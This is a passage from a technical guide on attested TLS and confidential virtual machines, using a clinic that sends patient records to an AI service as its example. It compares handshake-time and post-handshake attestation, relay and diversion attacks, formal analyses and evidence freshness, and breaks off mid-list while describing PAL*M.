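A self-signed certificate doesn't confirm the service's domain name either. A certificate authority can fix this by signing the extended certificate, but then ordinary clients will accept it too, and they ignore extra fields they don't recognise unless the server marks them as critical. The clinic should test that its software refuses a certificate with a valid name but no quote.

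### Attestation during the handshake

The evidence can cover a particular connection if the server requests it after the handshake has begun. Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, propose a TLS extension for this. The client lists the kinds of evidence it accepts in its ClientHello. After the ServerHello, both sides compute a value called the binder:

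base = KDF("attestation base", Hash(ClientHello … ServerHello))

binder = KDF(base, "attestation", Hash(server's public key))

KDF is a key derivation function, which here mixes its inputs much as a hash does. The server gets a quote with the binder in the report data and sends the quote with its certificate. The messages in the first line include random values and key shares from both sides, so evidence from another connection will contain a different binder. If the binder or the evidence is wrong, the client ends the handshake.

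This design also adds no round trip, and applications need little more than new settings. But the TLS libraries at both ends have to support the extension, and the handshake has to wait while the server gets the quote and the verifier appraises it. The draft doesn't yet define how the client passes the binder to a remote verifier, which the clinic would need.

*Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) reports preliminary timings from Markus Rudy, who worked on attested TLS for Contrast. On a local test network, setting up the connection and getting the evidence took a median of 1,020 milliseconds with TDX and 140 with AMD. Appraising the TDX evidence took another 340. Rudy didn't know why TDX was so slow, and concluded that saving a round trip was the wrong goal. Another participant objected that whether a round trip matters depends on distance, but a 100-millisecond round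 trip between continents would be only about 7% of the 1,360 milliseconds that TDX needed.

Rudy also found failures hard to diagnose, because a TLS error message has no room to explain why a verifier refused the evidence. A more serious dispute, covered in the next check, is whether the binder is enough to stop relay attacks, since the binder does not depend on the application keys.

### Attestation after the handshake

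The third option is to finish an ordinary handshake, then attest before sending any data. The draft by Sardar, Fossati and colleagues uses exported authenticators, which the IETF standardised as RFC 9261. These authenticators let either side of an open connection ask the other to authenticate again, with a new set of Certificate, CertificateVerify and Finished messages.

The link to the connection comes from the TLS exporter. This function derives a value from the connection's secrets, so the two ends get the same result and nobody else can compute it. In the version of 2 November 2026, the exchange works like this:

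1. The client sends an authenticator request that contains the verifier's nonce.
2. The CVM computes two values:

   exported value = TLS-Exporter("EXPORTER-cmw-attestation", request context, 32 bytes)

   binding value = Hash(public key ‖ exported value)

3. It gets evidence that contains the binding value and, separately, a hash of the public key. It sends this in the authenticator's Certificate message.
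4. The client computes the binding value from its own end of the connection, has the evidence appraised and sends data only if everything matches.

A TDX quote has 64 bytes of report data for both hashes. Two SHA-256 hashes fit exactly, but for connections that use SHA-384, the hashes would need 96 bytes, so the software would have to hash the two values together.

This exchange adds one round trip. *Application-Layer Transport for Exported Authenticators and Attestation* (Reddy and Tschofenig, 2026) proposes a way to carry it that adds a second, because the two sides first agree on formats. TLS itself stays the same, but both ends need a TLS library that supports exported authenticators and code for the exchange, either in the application or in a proxy in front of it. The draft also forbids shortcuts for resuming an earlier connection, because the exported value would change and no longer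 match the evidence.

If the server sends its evidence after the handshake, the AI service can require the client to log in before revealing anything about its hardware. During a handshake, the server has to send its evidence before the client has authenticated.

Sardar, who also co-wrote this draft, prefers attestation after the handshake to attestation during it, and says Google and Microsoft already attest after the handshake. Neither design is a standard. The responsible working group has adopted only a draft on use cases, according to its document list, IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*.

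In the July version of the draft, Sardar and colleagues used a different exporter label, so software written for that version computes different values. They also let a client in the passport model accept a verifier's result after checking only the signature and the client's own security requirements. They have since required the result to contain the binding value and the key hash. A clinic whose supplier says it "supports the draft" should ask which version the supplier means.

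### Holding back the data with TLSLatch

Attesting after the handshake leaves a gap in which the connection is open but the client hasn't checked the server. In the notes of the IETF's November 2025 *SEAT* meeting, Paul Wouters asks how anyone could formally show that an application won't use the connection during that gap.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (September 2026) presents TLSLatch, which closes the gap from outside the application. It consists of two small programs:

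- **On the server**, an agent inside the CVM watches outgoing ServerHello messages. It matches each key share to the local connection that sent it and gets evidence with a hash of that key share. It never accepts a key share that somebody else hands to it.
- **On the client**, a gate in the operating system's network layer lets the ClientHello out, then holds the client's Finished and all data. Meanwhile it checks the evidence against the key share that the client actually received. If they match, the gate releases the traffic and gets out of the way. Otherwise it drops the traffic.

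The application, TLS library and certificate stay the same. A stolen certificate key isn't enough to defeat the check, because the thief would also need the secret number behind a key share that the CVM had just created. The clinic has to trust the agent, the TLS library and the kernel in the CVM to keep that number secret, so the measurements have to cover all three. The proof also assumes full handshakes, with no resumed connections.

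The researchers tested TLSLatch on a CVM running on a processor from the Chinese maker Hygon, using Linux, Windows and macOS clients. A 1-kilobyte request took 2.89 to 5.84 milliseconds longer than with ordinary TLS, and a 64-megabyte request took 0.4% to 4.6% longer. The added time stayed close to 4 milliseconds even when they raised the network's round-trip time to 100 milliseconds, because the check runs alongside the handshake.

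Most of the delay comes from making a report, which takes 3.4 milliseconds. With 64 requests at a time, the server handled 271 a second, less than a tenth of the rate with ordinary TLS. These figures don't apply to the clinic's server, since getting evidence took hundreds of times longer in Rudy's TDX test. A batch mode restores most of the speed, but it releases data first and confirms the connection up to about five seconds later, which is too late to protect patient records.

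### Attesting the client

The AI service may also need evidence about the software that connects to it. All three TLS designs can attest both ends of a connection, and doing so with TLSLatch added 2.78 milliseconds for small requests. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers a different client, the ordinary program on a server that calls an SGX enclave. A malicious program could call a genuine enclave and misuse its results without changing the enclave's evidence. To detect this, a separate program called the attester daemon hashes the calling program's code while it runs, and a TPM signs measurements of the system. This evidence goes into an RA-TLS certificate with the enclave's own, and the enclave checks that the daemon's evidence comes from the same machine. Sasaki and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of protocols, but they assume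 that no attacker can alter the kernel after start-up, which SGX itself doesn't need to assume. The clinic has less need of PRA-TLS because a CVM also contains the calling programs, and the CVM's measurements can cover them.

### Releasing a key to an attested CVM

The clinic doesn't have to trust the connection if it encrypts the data to a key in the evidence. Usually it encrypts the data once with a random data key and leaves that key with a key broker, a service that releases secrets only after successful attestation. The CVM sends the broker evidence that covers the broker's nonce and a new public encryption key, again through the report data. If the evidence passes, the broker encrypts the data key with that public key and sends it. Whoever relays this message can't read it, because only the CVM has the matching private key. AWS's key service does this for Nitro enclaves. In Apple's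 Private Cloud Compute and Alibaba Cloud's confidential AI service, clients likewise encrypt their requests to keys that the servers have attested.

The method also suits a service with many servers. In the Kubernetes design by Asad and colleagues, the client can encrypt a request once and attach a copy of the data key for each CVM that might handle it. Each copy takes about 64 bytes, so 100 CVMs add 6.4 kilobytes. The client gets the list of public keys from a central attested service that signs it, and must trust that service to have checked every CVM.

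Attestation authenticates the CVM to the broker but not the broker to the CVM, because anyone can encrypt to a public key. If it matters where the data came from, the clinic also has to sign the message.

### The clinic's records, sent both ways

Suppose a doctor wants a summary of one patient's record while the patient is in the room. The clinic can use a connection with attestation after the handshake:

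1. The clinic's software opens a TLS connection and checks that the certificate belongs to the AI service.
2. It gets a nonce from its verifier and sends an authenticator request.
3. The measured program in the CVM checks the GPUs, then requests a quote with this report data:

   SHA-512(binding value ‖ key hash ‖ SHA-384(GPU report 1) ‖ … ‖ SHA-384(GPU report n))

4. The clinic's software computes the binding value itself and passes it to the verifier with the evidence.
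5. If everything passes, it sends the record and receives the summary on the same connection.

The formula in step 3 goes beyond the draft, so the clinic, the AI service and the verifier have to agree on it. At Rudy's speeds, the CPU part of the check takes over a second, but the clinic can keep the connection open for 200 records, which brings the time to about 7 milliseconds per record.

Suppose the clinic wants summaries of 10,000 old letters by morning. It encrypts the letters with a data key, uploads them to ordinary cloud storage and gives the key to a broker that it runs. A CVM starts, checks its GPUs and attests to the broker, which releases the data key. The CVM encrypts each summary with the same key before storing it. If the machine fails after 6,000 letters, a replacement attests with a new key pair and continues.

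| Situation | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A person is waiting for an answer | Connection | One check covers the session, and replies come back on the same channel |
| Data waits in storage or a queue | Key release | The sender doesn't have to be online when a CVM becomes free |
| A gateway outside the CVM ends the TLS connection | Key release | The gateway could read everything sent over that connection |
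| Any of several CVMs may take the job | Key release | The sender encrypts the data only once |
| An attacker may record traffic and steal keys later | Connection | Each TLS connection has fresh secrets, which both ends can delete |

Speed can also affect the choice. In the TLSLatch tests, Alibaba's method was faster for 1-kilobyte requests once the client had an attested key, but TLSLatch finished 64-megabyte transfers 44% to 82% sooner. Alibaba's software encrypts and re-encodes the whole payload on top of TLS, so the slowdown would matter more to a clinic that sends large scans than to one that sends short letters.

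With key release, the clinic should use a new data key for each batch. The broker can't take back a key it has released, so an intruder who takes over the CVM the next day could still open every letter encrypted with that key.

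## Stopping relayed evidence and diverted connections

The clinic's software now checks that the evidence covers the server's public key and that the server holds the matching private key. An attacker can still get around these checks in two ways. In a diversion attack, the clinic's connection ends at a different machine that has acceptable evidence of its own. In a relay attack, the connection ends at the attacker, who passes on genuine evidence from the machine the clinic wanted.

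### A diverted connection

RA-TLS, and an IETF draft for attestation during the handshake, put the evidence in place of the certificate that would normally confirm the server's name, as Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, point out. The client then learns which software the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker who controls part of the network could use this as follows:

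1. The attacker gets a TDX machine and starts the AI service's approved image on it.
2. The clinic looks up the address of the AI service, and the attacker returns the address of this other machine.
3. The clinic sends a ClientHello with a nonce.
4. The attacker's machine creates a key pair, gets a quote that covers the nonce and the public key, and sends the quote.
5. The processor is genuine, the measurements are on the clinic's list and the key matches, so the clinic sends its records.

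The attacker needs no stolen key or forged signature. If the TEE on the other machine has not been compromised, the approved software handles the records as usual and the attacker may gain little. However, the attacker owns that machine and can spend unlimited time attacking its hardware. Sardar and colleagues warn that one compromised TEE anywhere in the world could break all attested TLS connections, because clients would accept it in place of any other.

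Sardar (2025), in *Insights from Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols*, reports that RA-TLS and the IETF draft both failed to authenticate the server. All five handshake changes he tested fixed this. In one, the server signs the handshake twice, once with the physical machine's certified long-term key and once with the CVM's own key.

The clinic can get most of this protection without changing TLS by requiring both the evidence and an ordinary certificate for the service's name. Sheffer and colleagues recommend using the two together. The name check is reliable only while the certificate's private key stays secret. If the AI service copies that key to every machine it rents, an attacker who breaks into any one of them can impersonate the service.

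### Relayed evidence

For a relay attack, suppose the quote covers the clinic's nonce and the CVM's public key, and the attacker has a copy of the matching private key.

1. The clinic opens a connection to the AI service and sends a nonce. The attacker intercepts the connection.
2. The attacker opens a second connection, to the genuine CVM, and sends it the same nonce.
3. The CVM gets a quote that covers the nonce and its public key, and sends it to the attacker as it would to any client.
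4. The attacker copies the quote and the public key into its own reply to the clinic, and signs the clinic's handshake with the stolen key.
5. The clinic finds that the quote is fresh, the key matches and the signature is correct. It encrypts the records with keys that it shares with the attacker.

If the report data contains only a nonce, the attack is even easier because the attacker doesn't have to steal anything. It forwards the nonce, returns the quote and uses its own key pair.

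An ordinary certificate stops a relay only if it has a separate private key that the attacker lacks.

### How researchers tested the designs

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet analysed relay attacks in a paper for ESORICS 2026, a European security conference. They used ProVerif, a program that checks protocols. The user formally describes the messages each party sends and the goals the protocol should meet. ProVerif assumes an attacker who can read, block, change and invent messages on the network. For each goal, it searches for a proof that the goal holds or a sequence of messages that breaks it, but sometimes it finds neither.

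The attacker in this study can also obtain the CVM's short-lived TLS key. The model also allows for weak hash functions and key exchanges, but according to Sardar and colleagues, none of the published flaws depends on them. They started from a version of the protocol in which they had fixed diversion, so any remaining attack had to be a relay. The model covers only connections in which the server authenticates itself, and excludes handshakes based on a key the two sides already share.

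Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, gives the goals in one formula, which in words is:

If the client accepts evidence *e* on a connection with secret *x*, and the server issued *e* on a connection with secret *y*, then *x* = *y*.

In a relay attack, the clinic's secret and the CVM's secret belong to different connections, so the formula does not hold. The goal has three versions, each referring to a different secret.

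| Goal | Secret | What the secret depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared secret | The two key shares |
| 2 | Client's handshake key | The shared secret and the complete ClientHello and ServerHello |
| 3 | Client's application key | The shared secret and every message up to the server's Finished |

A design that reaches goal 3 also reaches goals 1 and 2, and one that reaches goal 2 also reaches goal 1. The clinic cares most about goal 3, because the application key encrypts the patient records.

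The researchers tested seven values that a server might put into its report data, then tested their own proposal. An "attestation nonce" is a nonce that the client sends specifically for the evidence. The "TLS nonce" is the random value in every ClientHello.

| Value in the report data | Where the researchers found it | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS nonce | Meta's AI service for WhatsApp, in an older specification | No | No | No |
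| Attestation nonce | | No | No | No |
| Server's public key | | No | No | No |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, an open-source proof of concept, Meta's updated specification | No | No | No |
| Early exporter | | Yes | No | No |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | | Yes | No | No |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | Version 06 of the IETF draft | Yes | No | No |
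| The researchers' proposal | | Yes | Yes | No |

Both sides compute the early exporter from the ClientHello, which includes the client's key share. An attacker who opens a second connection with its own key share therefore gets evidence that doesn't match the clinic's connection. But the early exporter doesn't cover the ServerHello, so using it can't achieve goal 2.

A binder of the kind the researchers propose also takes in the server's half of the exchange. In Sardar's 2025 presentation, it has this form:

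binder = KDF(handshake secret, Hash(ClientHello … ServerHello), attestation nonce)

The handshake secret comes from the two key shares, so only the two ends of the connection can compute the binder.

None of the designs reaches goal 3, because the application key doesn't exist yet when the CVM requests its quote. The key depends on the server's Finished message, which the server sends after its evidence. Sardar and colleagues conclude that attestation during the handshake may be unable to reach goal 3 on its own.

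### What the CVE covers

The researchers reported the problem privately on 7 October 2025. The developers of Cocos AI, a platform for computing on several organisations' combined data inside CVMs, acknowledged it on 14 December and announced it on 27 February 2026. They published an advisory on 23 March that rated the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10. On 26 March, the flaw received the identifier CVE-2026-33697 and a score of 7.5.

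The CVE applies only to CoCoS, the Cocos AI software. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected. The researchers say the same weakness exists elsewhere, but the support for that varies.

| Product or specification | Who has confirmed the relay flaw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI | The vendor | It published a plan to move to attestation after the handshake |
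| Proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group | The project, on 17 July 2026 | The project archived the code on 22 July |
| IETF draft for attestation in TLS | The researchers | The draft's authors withdrew it on 23 July |
| Contrast | Edgeless Systems, its developer, in an advisory of 29 July with a score of 7.4 | The researchers still listed it as vulnerable in September |
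| Privasys libraries for attested TLS | The vendor, in July and September | It archived the old design on 4 September and moved to attestation after the handshake |
| Meta's AI service for WhatsApp | The researchers | Meta's white paper still binds the evidence to a nonce and a public key |

Privasys also published an advisory for a diversion attack on 6 September, so diversion has affected shipped software as well.

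Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, but the scores they compare are poor evidence for that. They compare the score of 7.5 with the lower scores of several hardware attacks, and they also include TEE.fail, which has no CVE and no score. TEE.fail let its discoverers sign any TDX quote they liked, and a forged quote would defeat every check in this chapter. The vendors' guarantees do not cover physical attacks, so the clinic can infer little about the danger from a missing score.

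### Meta's current design

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, version of 20 October 2026) describes a program inside the CVM that creates a new key pair for each client's request. The program bundles a nonce from the ClientHello with certificates and proofs from a public log. The report data contains a hash of the public key and a hash of the bundle. This design corresponds to the row for a nonce and a public key in the researchers' results, a combination that meets none of the three goals.

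Meta says that a match between the key in the report and the key in the certificate binds the report to the session. The researchers dispute this because a match shows which key the evidence covers but not which connection. The white paper's description of the attested connection includes no value derived from the connection's shared secret.

Creating a new key for each request makes the attack harder. If a server keeps one key for weeks, an attacker who steals it once can relay evidence until the server replaces it. With Meta's design, the attacker would have to steal each new key during the handshake. That requires lasting access to the CVM's memory, or a fault that makes its keys predictable.

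Meta also publishes a log of authorised host identities. If WhatsApp's client accepts only hosts listed in that log, it can refuse a connection diverted to an AMD machine outside Meta's fleet. The log doesn't stop a relay, because the relayed evidence comes from an authorised machine.

### How realistic a leaked key is

The most obvious objection to the relay attack is that an attacker who can read a private key from the CVM's memory can probably read the patient records there too. OffSeq likewise says that only an attacker with physical access or an advanced side-channel attack could extract the key needed to exploit the Cocos AI flaw.

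There are easier ways to get a key without being able to read everything else:

- **Delivery from outside.** As noted earlier, whoever made the key may still have a copy.
- **A bug in the CVM's software.** Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in the OpenSSL library, let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, and those pieces could include private keys.
- **Poor random numbers.** On some AMD Zen 5 processors, certain forms of an instruction for random numbers could return values that were not random enough while reporting success (CVE-2025-62626). Software that relied on them might create a key that an attacker could guess. Restoring a CVM from an old copy can have a similar effect if it repeats earlier "random" values.

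The quote looks the same in all three cases.

Participants in SEAT, the IETF working group for attested TLS, argued about this assumption in March 2026. According to IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*, Ionuț Mihalcea, who co-wrote the drafts for attestation during and after the handshake, asked why the analysis considered only a leak of this key when another might leak instead. Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems disagreed that a leaked private key means everything is lost, because the TLS key exchange keeps recorded traffic secret even after somebody steals the certificate key.

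Rudy's comparison is a good reason to take the attack seriously. Attestation should further limit what a thief can do with a stolen key by showing that the connection ends in the CVM. Evidence that covers only the stolen key adds no protection against that thief. For the clinic, the assumption that the key is stolen is most realistic when the key comes from outside the CVM or stays in use for a long time, and least realistic when measured code creates a new key for each connection.

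### Whether public handshake messages are enough

The draft by Sheffer and colleagues replaces the withdrawn draft and uses the binder described earlier. Anyone on the network can see the ClientHello and ServerHello that go into the binder. Sardar and colleagues say the binder can't stop a relay because the binder contains no shared secret. Sheffer and colleagues reply that the value must be unique to the connection but doesn't need to be secret, and that it resists relays as well as an exported value does.

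The small numbers from the TLS handshake described earlier show how their argument works. The clinic's key share was 8 and the CVM's was 17, which gave both sides the secret 12. Suppose the attacker has stolen the CVM's certificate key and intercepts the connection:

- The attacker picks the secret number 9 and sends the clinic its own key share, 11. The clinic's messages now contain 8 and 11. The CVM creates evidence only for connections that contain its own share, so the binder doesn't match and the clinic refuses.
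- The attacker passes on the CVM's share, 17, instead. The binder matches, but the connection's secret is 12. To compute it, the attacker would need the clinic's secret number or the CVM's, and the certificate key reveals neither.

This reasoning seems sound for the relay described above if the TLS code inside the CVM computes the binder itself. If that code runs outside the CVM, a compromised host can submit any binder and get valid-looking evidence for it. Sheffer and colleagues acknowledge this and require the TEE to check the binder against the key it holds. An exported value would need similar care, because the attacker at the end of the clinic's connection can also compute it and could submit it to a CVM that signs whatever it receives.

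Sardar and colleagues have nevertheless published what they describe as a proof that this binder is insecure. They say the proof has a ProVerif version and a paper version, and that some working group members have reproduced the result. In their analysis, the draft fails goal 3.

That failure doesn't necessarily let an attacker read the records. If both sides have the same handshake key but different application keys, somebody must have changed the encrypted part of the handshake, which requires keys that a thief with only the certificate key doesn't have. The attack would need a further leak or a weakness in the cryptography. But Sheffer and colleagues write that their design still needs formal validation, so the clinic would be relying on an informal argument.

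### Whether attestation after the handshake reaches the third goal

The exported value used after the handshake depends on the shared secret and on every message up to the server's Finished. The same inputs determine the application key, so a quote containing this value can meet goal 3.

That is a good reason to expect a proof, but no completed proof is public. In their March 2026 presentation, Sardar and colleagues still described the formal analysis as unfinished. In April, Sardar summarized the status of this design as "no known attacks". In July, Sardar (2026) restated the three goals in *Binding Properties for draft-fossati-seat-expat* and explained why goal 2 is not enough, but gave no result for the design.

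At the March meeting, Sardar thanked Nathanael Ritz, who had proposed a design of his own, for independently verifying the draft. The draft has since changed, so someone would have to repeat the verification for the current version.

Another gap appears when a client asks for evidence more than once on the same connection. Jonathan Hoyland, who formally analysed the underlying authenticators, told the meeting that they don't guarantee two answers come from the same device. Sardar expected TPM measurements to provide that guarantee, but the ProVerif model treated those measurements as constants.

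### The choice in the SEAT group

Four of the five people who wrote the draft for attestation during the handshake also co-wrote the one for attestation after it, so the two sides of the dispute overlap. These four see advantages in having the TLS library handle all of the attestation, since each side then knows what it is connected to as soon as the connection opens.

Sardar and colleagues ask what attestation during the handshake adds if the client has to attest again later anyway. A connection that lasts all day needs repeated checks, and the only settled way to repeat them for a server in the current draft is to reconnect. Supporting two mechanisms also requires two sets of code. Sardar quotes Michael Richardson, an IETF participant, who warned in a related discussion that code that runs only once, when a device joins a network, will contain bugs that nobody fixes.

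The clinic would gain little from combining the two. If its software sends nothing until the evidence passes, attesting immediately after the handshake also protects the first record. Attestation during the handshake suits short connections, or applications that nobody can modify, better.

The group's charter also doesn't allow a solution to change TLS messages or the way TLS derives its keys. Sardar argued in March that the draft for attestation during the handshake still broke this rule, while Sheffer considered it within the charter. In November 2025, the responsible area director, Paul Wouters, had said that nothing was excluded yet, according to the IETF's published notes.

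SEAT has received requests to adopt both drafts. At the March meeting, 7 people had read the latest draft for attestation during the handshake and 19 had not. The chairs wanted to adopt the use cases first and then compare the solutions against them. So far SEAT has adopted only the use cases, so a supplier can't cite an IETF decision in favour of either design.

### What the clinic should do now

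The clinic should choose attestation after the handshake, with an exported value in the report data. No one has published an attack on this design, and several vendors already use it or are moving to it. It has no finished proof, so the clinic should keep the software easy to update, but that doesn't justify staying with a design that fails all three goals.

1. Ask the supplier for the exact formula for the report data. An answer such as "a nonce and the public key" means that the relay attack works if the key leaks.
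2. Require a valid certificate for the AI service's name in addition to the evidence. For a fixed set of servers, also keep a list of permitted machine identifiers, although the provider would have to supply the list and the clinic would have to trust it.
3. Compute the exported value from the clinic's own end of the connection. The software must never accept a value that the server sends for comparison.
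4. Confirm that measured code inside the CVM computes the exported value, and that the CVM meets the earlier conditions for creating keys and requesting quotes.
5. Send no record until all these checks have passed.

If the supplier can't change its design yet, it should at least create a new key inside the CVM for each connection. The clinic could also encrypt the records to a separate key in the evidence, as with a key broker. A relayed connection would then give the attacker only ciphertext, unless the attacker had also stolen the encryption key. The CVM should therefore replace that key often and never use it for TLS. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) recommends a similar approach, in which a client attests first and provides secrets afterwards. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a product built this way.

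The clinic should ask the supplier to demonstrate both attacks with made-up records. To demonstrate diversion, the supplier can run the approved image on a machine in another account and direct the clinic's test connection there. To demonstrate a relay, the supplier can build a test image that deliberately leaks its TLS key, add that image's measurements to a test policy, and pass the image's evidence on from a second machine. The clinic's software should refuse both connections before it sends any records.

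## Keeping evidence current after launch

The checks so far describe the server at one moment, but the clinic may keep a connection open all day. During that time, an intruder could take over the CVM, or Intel could disclose a flaw in its firmware. The clinic therefore has to decide how old a passing check can get before it stops sending records.

### Three different ages

- **The age of the evidence** is the time since the processor signed the quote and the GPU signed its report.
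- **The age of the verdict** is the time since the verifier appraised that evidence. A verifier may reuse stored evidence, so a one-minute-old token can depend on a quote from the morning.
- **The age of the vendor data** is the time since Intel or NVIDIA issued the patch levels, revocation lists and reference values that the verifier used.

A token's expiry time limits only the age of the verdict.

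The measurements can be older than the signature on them. If the CVM started twelve days ago, a quote signed now contains a twelve-day-old MRTD. Birkholz and colleagues make the signer responsible for ensuring such values still hold. A TDX processor cannot do this for MRTD because MRTD, by design, describes only the CVM's initial memory.

### Timestamps, nonces and epoch identifiers

RFC 9334 describes three ways to show that evidence is recent.

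With **timestamps**, the attester signs the time along with its measurements, and the verifier compares that time with its own clock. This needs no extra message, but both clocks must be trustworthy and roughly synchronised, and the verifier must allow for the largest permitted difference between them. According to Birkholz and colleagues, many TEEs have access only to an untrusted clock outside the TEE. On the clinic's server, the cloud provider could set such a clock a day ahead, collect evidence, and present it the next day as new.

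With a **nonce**, only the verifier needs a clock. If the verifier sends a nonce at 10:00:00 and receives a quote containing it at 10:00:02, the processor signed the quote within those two seconds. The verifier has to remember each nonce and reject it if it appears again. The method requires a round trip, and it fails if anyone can predict the nonce or if the software doesn't compare it. Auditors of WhatsApp's AI service found that its evidence could be replayed.

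A nonce does not show who produced the evidence, because the party that returned the quote may have forwarded the nonce to somebody else's processor (a relay attack). Only the key or exported value in the report data can link the quote to the party that returned it.

With **epoch identifiers**, a distributor regularly sends a new value to all participants, and attesters include the latest one in their evidence. This suits large groups of machines because the verifier doesn't have to store a nonce for each one. Messages take time to arrive, so a verifier normally accepts the previous identifier too. If the distributor sends a new identifier every ten minutes, evidence can be almost twenty minutes old and still be accepted.

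An attacker who can change epoch identifiers can keep every participant stuck in one epoch. Signing and numbering the identifiers prevents this and reveals when any are missing, but an attacker can still delay them. A verifier that receives its identifiers an hour late will accept hour-old evidence as current, even if someone has compromised the machine since then.

The clinic should use nonces, since it is already in contact with the server.

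### Eight hours in the sample token

The sample token in the draft by Kostal and colleagues is valid for eight hours, from 21:13:01 UTC on 2 December 2025 to 05:13:01 the next morning. A clinic that checks only the expiry time could send a record at five in the morning based on an appraisal from the evening before.

The CVM's runtime data contains the nonce "MaaSandbox Nonce : 12/2/2025 9:13:01 PM", whose timestamp is the second the token becomes valid. Anyone who knows this pattern can predict future nonces. An operator could have a sound CVM sign quotes containing them in advance, then present those quotes after an intruder has taken over. A real nonce should be random. The token's issue time, in October 2022, is also inconsistent with its validity period. Software should reject a token whose dates disagree.

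### How long a known flaw can go unnoticed

The age of the vendor data usually matters much more than the eight hours. As described earlier, Intel's default collateral starts to enforce a fix 12 months after disclosure, and each file is typically valid for 30 days. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* gives the dates for a group of TDX flaws disclosed in February 2026. For a verifier that uses the default, the longest delay works out like this:

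| Date | Event | Time since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2026 | Intel discloses the flaws, and the early collateral enforces the fixes | 0 |
| 10 February 2027 | The default collateral enforces them too | 365 days |
| 12 March 2027 | The last copy of the old collateral expires | 395 days |
| Eight hours later | The last token based on that copy expires | 395 days and 8 hours |

With early collateral, the same calculation gives 30 days and 8 hours. Either figure grows if the clinic keeps using a connection after the token expires.

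The year-long gap is fairly new. According to Fortanix, a confidential computing company, valid versions of the patch-level file used to be at most six weeks apart. Intel extended the gap to six months for its March 2024 update and to 12 months for its November 2024 update. Fortanix warned that a provider could delay security updates for a year without the customer being able to tell, and says it raised the problem with Intel in September 2024. Intel has since added the evaluation numbers described earlier.

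A provider that runs the cache supplying the collateral can keep using old collateral for the full 30 days but can't extend that period. Intel describes how an operator can download the old collateral the day before the new version appears and use it until it expires. After that, the old collateral works only if the verifying software ignores the warning that it has expired, so the clinic's verifier should treat that warning as a failure.

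Intel says its Trust Authority service applies new patch levels as soon as they are published, so the year's delay doesn't apply to its customers. However, a customer's own policy can reintroduce a long delay. One of Intel's sample policies accepts an out-of-date platform for seven months from the date of its patch level. The platform in the sample token has a patch level dated 14 May 2025, so it would pass until 14 December, even though Intel disclosed the two flaws listed in the token on 12 August. According to a comment in the sample policy, a platform must be both current and within the seven months, but the code accepts one that meets either condition.

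The clinic can avoid this by counting from the disclosure of the missing fix. To check whether the clinic's verifier is out of date, *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* recommends comparing the evaluation number in the verifier's collateral with Intel's published list of recent numbers.

### What the launch measurement leaves out

Even with a random nonce and new collateral, four kinds of change leave MRTD as it was:

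- The service downloads a program or a new model after starting.
- An intruder exploits a bug in software that the clinic approved.
- An administrator changes a setting, such as where the service sends its logs.
- The provider replaces a GPU.

The draft by Kostal and colleagues assumes that the last of these cannot happen. After any such change, the clinic has to have the whole server attested again.

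Several measures can narrow the gap. None of them closes it, because the server can change immediately after it signs the evidence.

| Measure | What it adds | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a run-time register before loading code or settings | A record of each item | The developer has to cover every way of loading something, and the clinic has to approve each hash | Anything the software does not record |
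| Keeping an integrity log of loaded files | A hash of each program file that the kernel loads | Long logs, and many new hashes after a system update | Code that never exists as a file |
| Repeating attestation on the open connection | Changes in the registers, patch level or GPUs | About 1.4 seconds for each TDX check in Rudy's test | Changes between checks that leave no record |
| Shortening token lifetimes | An earlier end to an old verdict | More calls to the verifier, and less time to ride out an outage | Changes since the quote, if the verifier reuses old evidence |
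| Restarting after a patch | An empty memory and a launch on the fixed version | Interrupted work and time to reload the model | An intruder who comes back through another bug |

Run-time registers and file logs work best against an intruder who starts a new program in the ordinary way, because the kernel hashes the file and extends the register before the program runs. Even if the program then takes over the kernel, it can't remove its own entry.

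To repeat attestation on an open connection, the clinic sends another authenticator request. Under the draft by Sardar and colleagues, each request has a new context, which changes the exported value and so requires new evidence. The clinic should also require the same CVM key as before, because the underlying protocol doesn't guarantee that two answers come from the same device.

A shorter token lifetime helps only if the clinic's software checks the token's age before sending each record. Many programs check it only when they open a connection.

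Whether a patch needs a restart depends on the flaw. Intel fixes the February 2026 flaws with a new version of the TDX module. Some hypervisors can install it while CVMs keep running, but others have to restart the server. Some earlier fixes need a new BIOS and a full power cycle. As with AMD's firmware updates, the clinic should ask for a new CVM even if the provider can update the module without a restart.

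Birkholz and colleagues also describe a hardware watchdog, a timer that restarts a device unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results. It defends against malware that blocks restarts to prevent updates. The provider would control the timer on a rented server, so the clinic's practical equivalent is to stop sending records if fresh results don't arrive.

### A compromise in memory

The biggest remaining gap is an attack that changes only memory. Suppose an attacker sends the AI service a malformed letter that triggers a bug in the program that reads it, and the attacker's instructions then run inside that approved program. No file is loaded, so the log gains no entry and the registers stay the same. The CVM still has its key and can compute the correct exported value. Even if the clinic attests the server every ten minutes, it will keep getting valid quotes while the attacker reads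 the records.

More frequent attestation does not help here. The clinic can instead ask for less software in the CVM, rules that stop the CVM from connecting to unknown addresses, and deletion of each record once its summary is finished. Regular restarts limit how long an intruder can stay without breaking in again.

### PAL*M: attesting what the model did

PAL*M, the January 2026 system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, goes beyond launch by attesting individual operations, such as fine-tuning a model or answering a prompt. For one answer, it works as follows:

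1. The client sends a prompt and a challenge, which serves as a nonce.
2. Measured software in a TDX CVM loads the prompt and the model, and hashes both.
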